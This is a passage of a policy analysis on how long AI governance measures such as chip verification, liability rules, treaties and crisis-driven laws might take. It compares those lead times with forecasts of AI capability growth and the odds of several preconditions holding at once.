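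Verification hardware should let one government check a rule about computation in another's data centres. Location checks could spread within a year because prototypes already run on existing chips. The estimates that Ansari cites for more advanced functions add up to between

1.5 + 4 = 5.5 years and 4 + 4 = 8 years

for development and then deployment. The four years for deployment may be too pessimistic. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the computing capacity that the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued and every new chip carried the device, such chips would provide

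1 − 1/2.5³ ≈ 94%

of all capacity after three years. A device built into a chip lasts as long as the chip and is hard to remove, but no country can make a rival trust it.

Liability and government purchasing are both meant to get developers to accept safety rules. The first chatbot lawsuits changed products in about a year, and law clear enough for serious bargaining might take two to four years. Precedents last, although a legislature can override them with one statute. Purchasing rules work faster, but new administrations replace them within months, and the government's influence shrinks as developers' commercial revenue grows. Both approaches work best when the rule costs the developer little.

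The goal of a taboo is for officials to stop considering a particular use of AI. The nuclear powers could make a joint promise about AI in launch decisions within one to three years, since several have already made one, but a taboo would probably take longer to form, as the one against using nuclear weapons took about fifteen years. The chance of creating a taboo is low because nuclear launch is the only use where the line is fairly clear and countries would give up little by abstaining. A taboo fades slowly as long as other countries object to violations, and because it depends on their objections, one government can't create it alone.

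### How long treaties and statutes take

Most agreements and safety laws take years even when they succeed.

| Rule | Begun | Finished | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965: first drafts | 1970: in force | 5 |
| Law of the Sea Convention | 1973: talks begin | 1994: in force | 21 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 2006: UN resolution | 2014: in force | 8 |
| Minamata Convention on mercury | 2010: talks begin | 2017: in force | 7 |
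| US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | 1933: first bill | 1938: signed | 5 |
| US Toxic Substances Control Act | 1971: proposal | 1976: signed | 5 |
| EU AI Act | 2021: proposal | 2024: in force | 3 |

The median time is seven and a half years for the treaties and five for the statutes. These are a few well-known cases that all succeeded, so typical times are probably longer. In 1993 the UN called for a treaty to end production of fissile material for nuclear weapons, and governments had not concluded one three decades later.

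### How much time there may be

Epoch AI's capability index gives a rough idea of how far AI might advance in that time. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in September 2024. Models without that feature improved by 6 points a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model of June 2024, scored 130, and GPT-5 scored 150 fourteen months later. If the trend continued through five years of work on verification, the score would rise by

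5 × 14 = 70 points

or three and a half times the distance between those two models. Progress may also be speeding up. Extending the trend from September 2024 gives a score of about 167 for November 2026, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which puts it about six months ahead. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is just one data point.

OpenAI's pretraining loss (lower is better) has changed more abruptly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the new rate, it falls as much in ten months as it previously did in nearly six years. But the forum user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, so the gains from two years of research may have shown up all at once. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that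 OpenAI measured loss on a small set of text, which could make the data misleading, although he doubts that this explains the change.

The broad capability indices show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

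People draw very different conclusions about full recursive self-improvement. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have recently improved at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thinks AI probably caused most of the speedup but has no decisive evidence (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

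Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI's help with research explains at all why Anthropic's scores began to rise faster. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later.

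Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data from inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, an extrapolation from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 times those that OpenAI's models manage in its own work. That sounds like a huge gap, but 33 is only about five doublings. If real task lengths doubled every four to seven months, as benchmark task lengths do, the gap would be a delay of

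5 × 4 = 20 months to 5 × 7 = 35 months

Naam finds that task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October, so the delay could be longer.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect governments to have the most time. They think AI's abilities will keep improving quickly, but that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society. For example, a new drug still needs clinical trials, however quickly AI finds it. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

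This is a good reason to expect governments to have several years to make rules on AI in medicine or employment. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker can break into a hospital's computers without waiting for the hospital to reorganise. A frontier developer can also adopt its own model for research much faster than a hospital can adopt one. Governments therefore have less time to create the conditions that would restrain frontier training than to make most other AI rules.

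Governments and developers could also slow AI development. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, and to cross each one only after they get better at understanding and monitoring their models. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. That would be enough time to test inspection methods but not to negotiate a typical treaty.

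### The chance of having several conditions at once

An agreement to limit frontier training might need few capable developers, a shared belief in the danger, visible compliance and developers who accept the rule. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each condition has a 60% chance of being in place by a given date. If the four are independent, the chance of having them all is

0.6⁴ ≈ 13%

If they rise and fall together completely, it is 60%. Reality is probably somewhere in between. Imagine an even chance of a shock that makes governments take AI seriously. Each condition then has a 90% chance after the shock and a 30% chance without it, so the average is still 60%. The chance of having all four is

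½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.3⁴ ≈ 33%

A regime may not need every condition, however.

| Conditions needed | Independent | Shared shock | Completely linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 13% | 33% | 60% |
| Any three | 48% | 52% | 60% |
| Any two | 82% | 67% | 60% |

An agreement that needs only three of the four conditions has roughly an even chance of success, whether or not the conditions are correlated. Some agreements can realistically do without one. The rules for oil tankers succeeded although most shipping states opposed them, because inspectors could see the equipment. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a larger reward for restraint can make up for weaker detection. Doing without visible compliance altogether would be much harder, particularly between rivals.

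A crisis can change several conditions at once by convincing officials of the danger, persuading developers to accept rules and releasing money for verification, all in the same month. A change of government can also change several at once. In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked an October 2023 order that made developers report large training runs. Within months it had also replaced the rules on purchasing and abandoned worldwide chip licensing.

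Creating one condition can also make another less likely. For instance, if tighter chip controls led China to refuse joint monitoring, the chance of having all four could fall below 13%.

### What a crisis can speed up

About six months after the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986, a treaty took effect that obliged governments to warn one another of accidents that might spread radiation across borders. The treaty on the safety of the power plants themselves did not take effect until 1996. A shock seems to speed up obligations that are easy to meet, such as sharing information, much more than demanding ones.

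Chatham House compared three crises to find out why some lead to lasting rules. The 2008 financial crisis hit all the major economies, experts broadly understood how it spread, and central banks already had the power to act. The 2017 WannaCry attack infected more than 200,000 computers in a day. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction. Covid-19 was far deadlier than either. Yet governments argued over its origin, distrusted experts, blamed one another, and built little that would help with the next pandemic.

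The cause of an AI crisis could easily be disputed, as the origin of Covid-19 was. The evidence would be in a company's files, and investigators might disagree about whether to blame the model, its developer or the person who gave it instructions. If the incident harmed only one country, that country's rivals would also be tempted to see an advantage. An agreement would be more likely after a failure in banking or electricity that hit both the United States and China.

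Preparing before a crisis can shorten the response. If engineers had already developed verification devices, Ansari's estimate of five and a half to eight years would fall to the four years needed for deployment, or less if technicians could add the devices to existing chips. Trial inspections at data centres would also save time, as they did at chemical plants, and so would a standing scientific panel.

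The American drug law of 1938 shows how much a prepared draft helps. Congress had been debating a bill since 1933. In the autumn of 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Lawmakers added a requirement that companies show a new drug is safe before selling it, and the president signed the law about eight months after the deaths.

A crisis can produce a bad law just as quickly if no good draft is ready. After several dog attacks in 1991, the British Parliament took about two months to pass a law banning four types of dog, which the police had to identify mainly by appearance. Hospital admissions for dog bites in England rose over the following decades. Legislators could make the same mistake with AI by banning whichever kind of model caused the last accident. The people with the least influence can also have to live with rules that others wrote in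 a hurry, as developing countries did after 2008.

An expiry date gives legislators a chance to correct such mistakes, but they may not take it. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, widening the government's surveillance powers. Congress set many of those powers to expire at the end of 2005, but later made most of them permanent.
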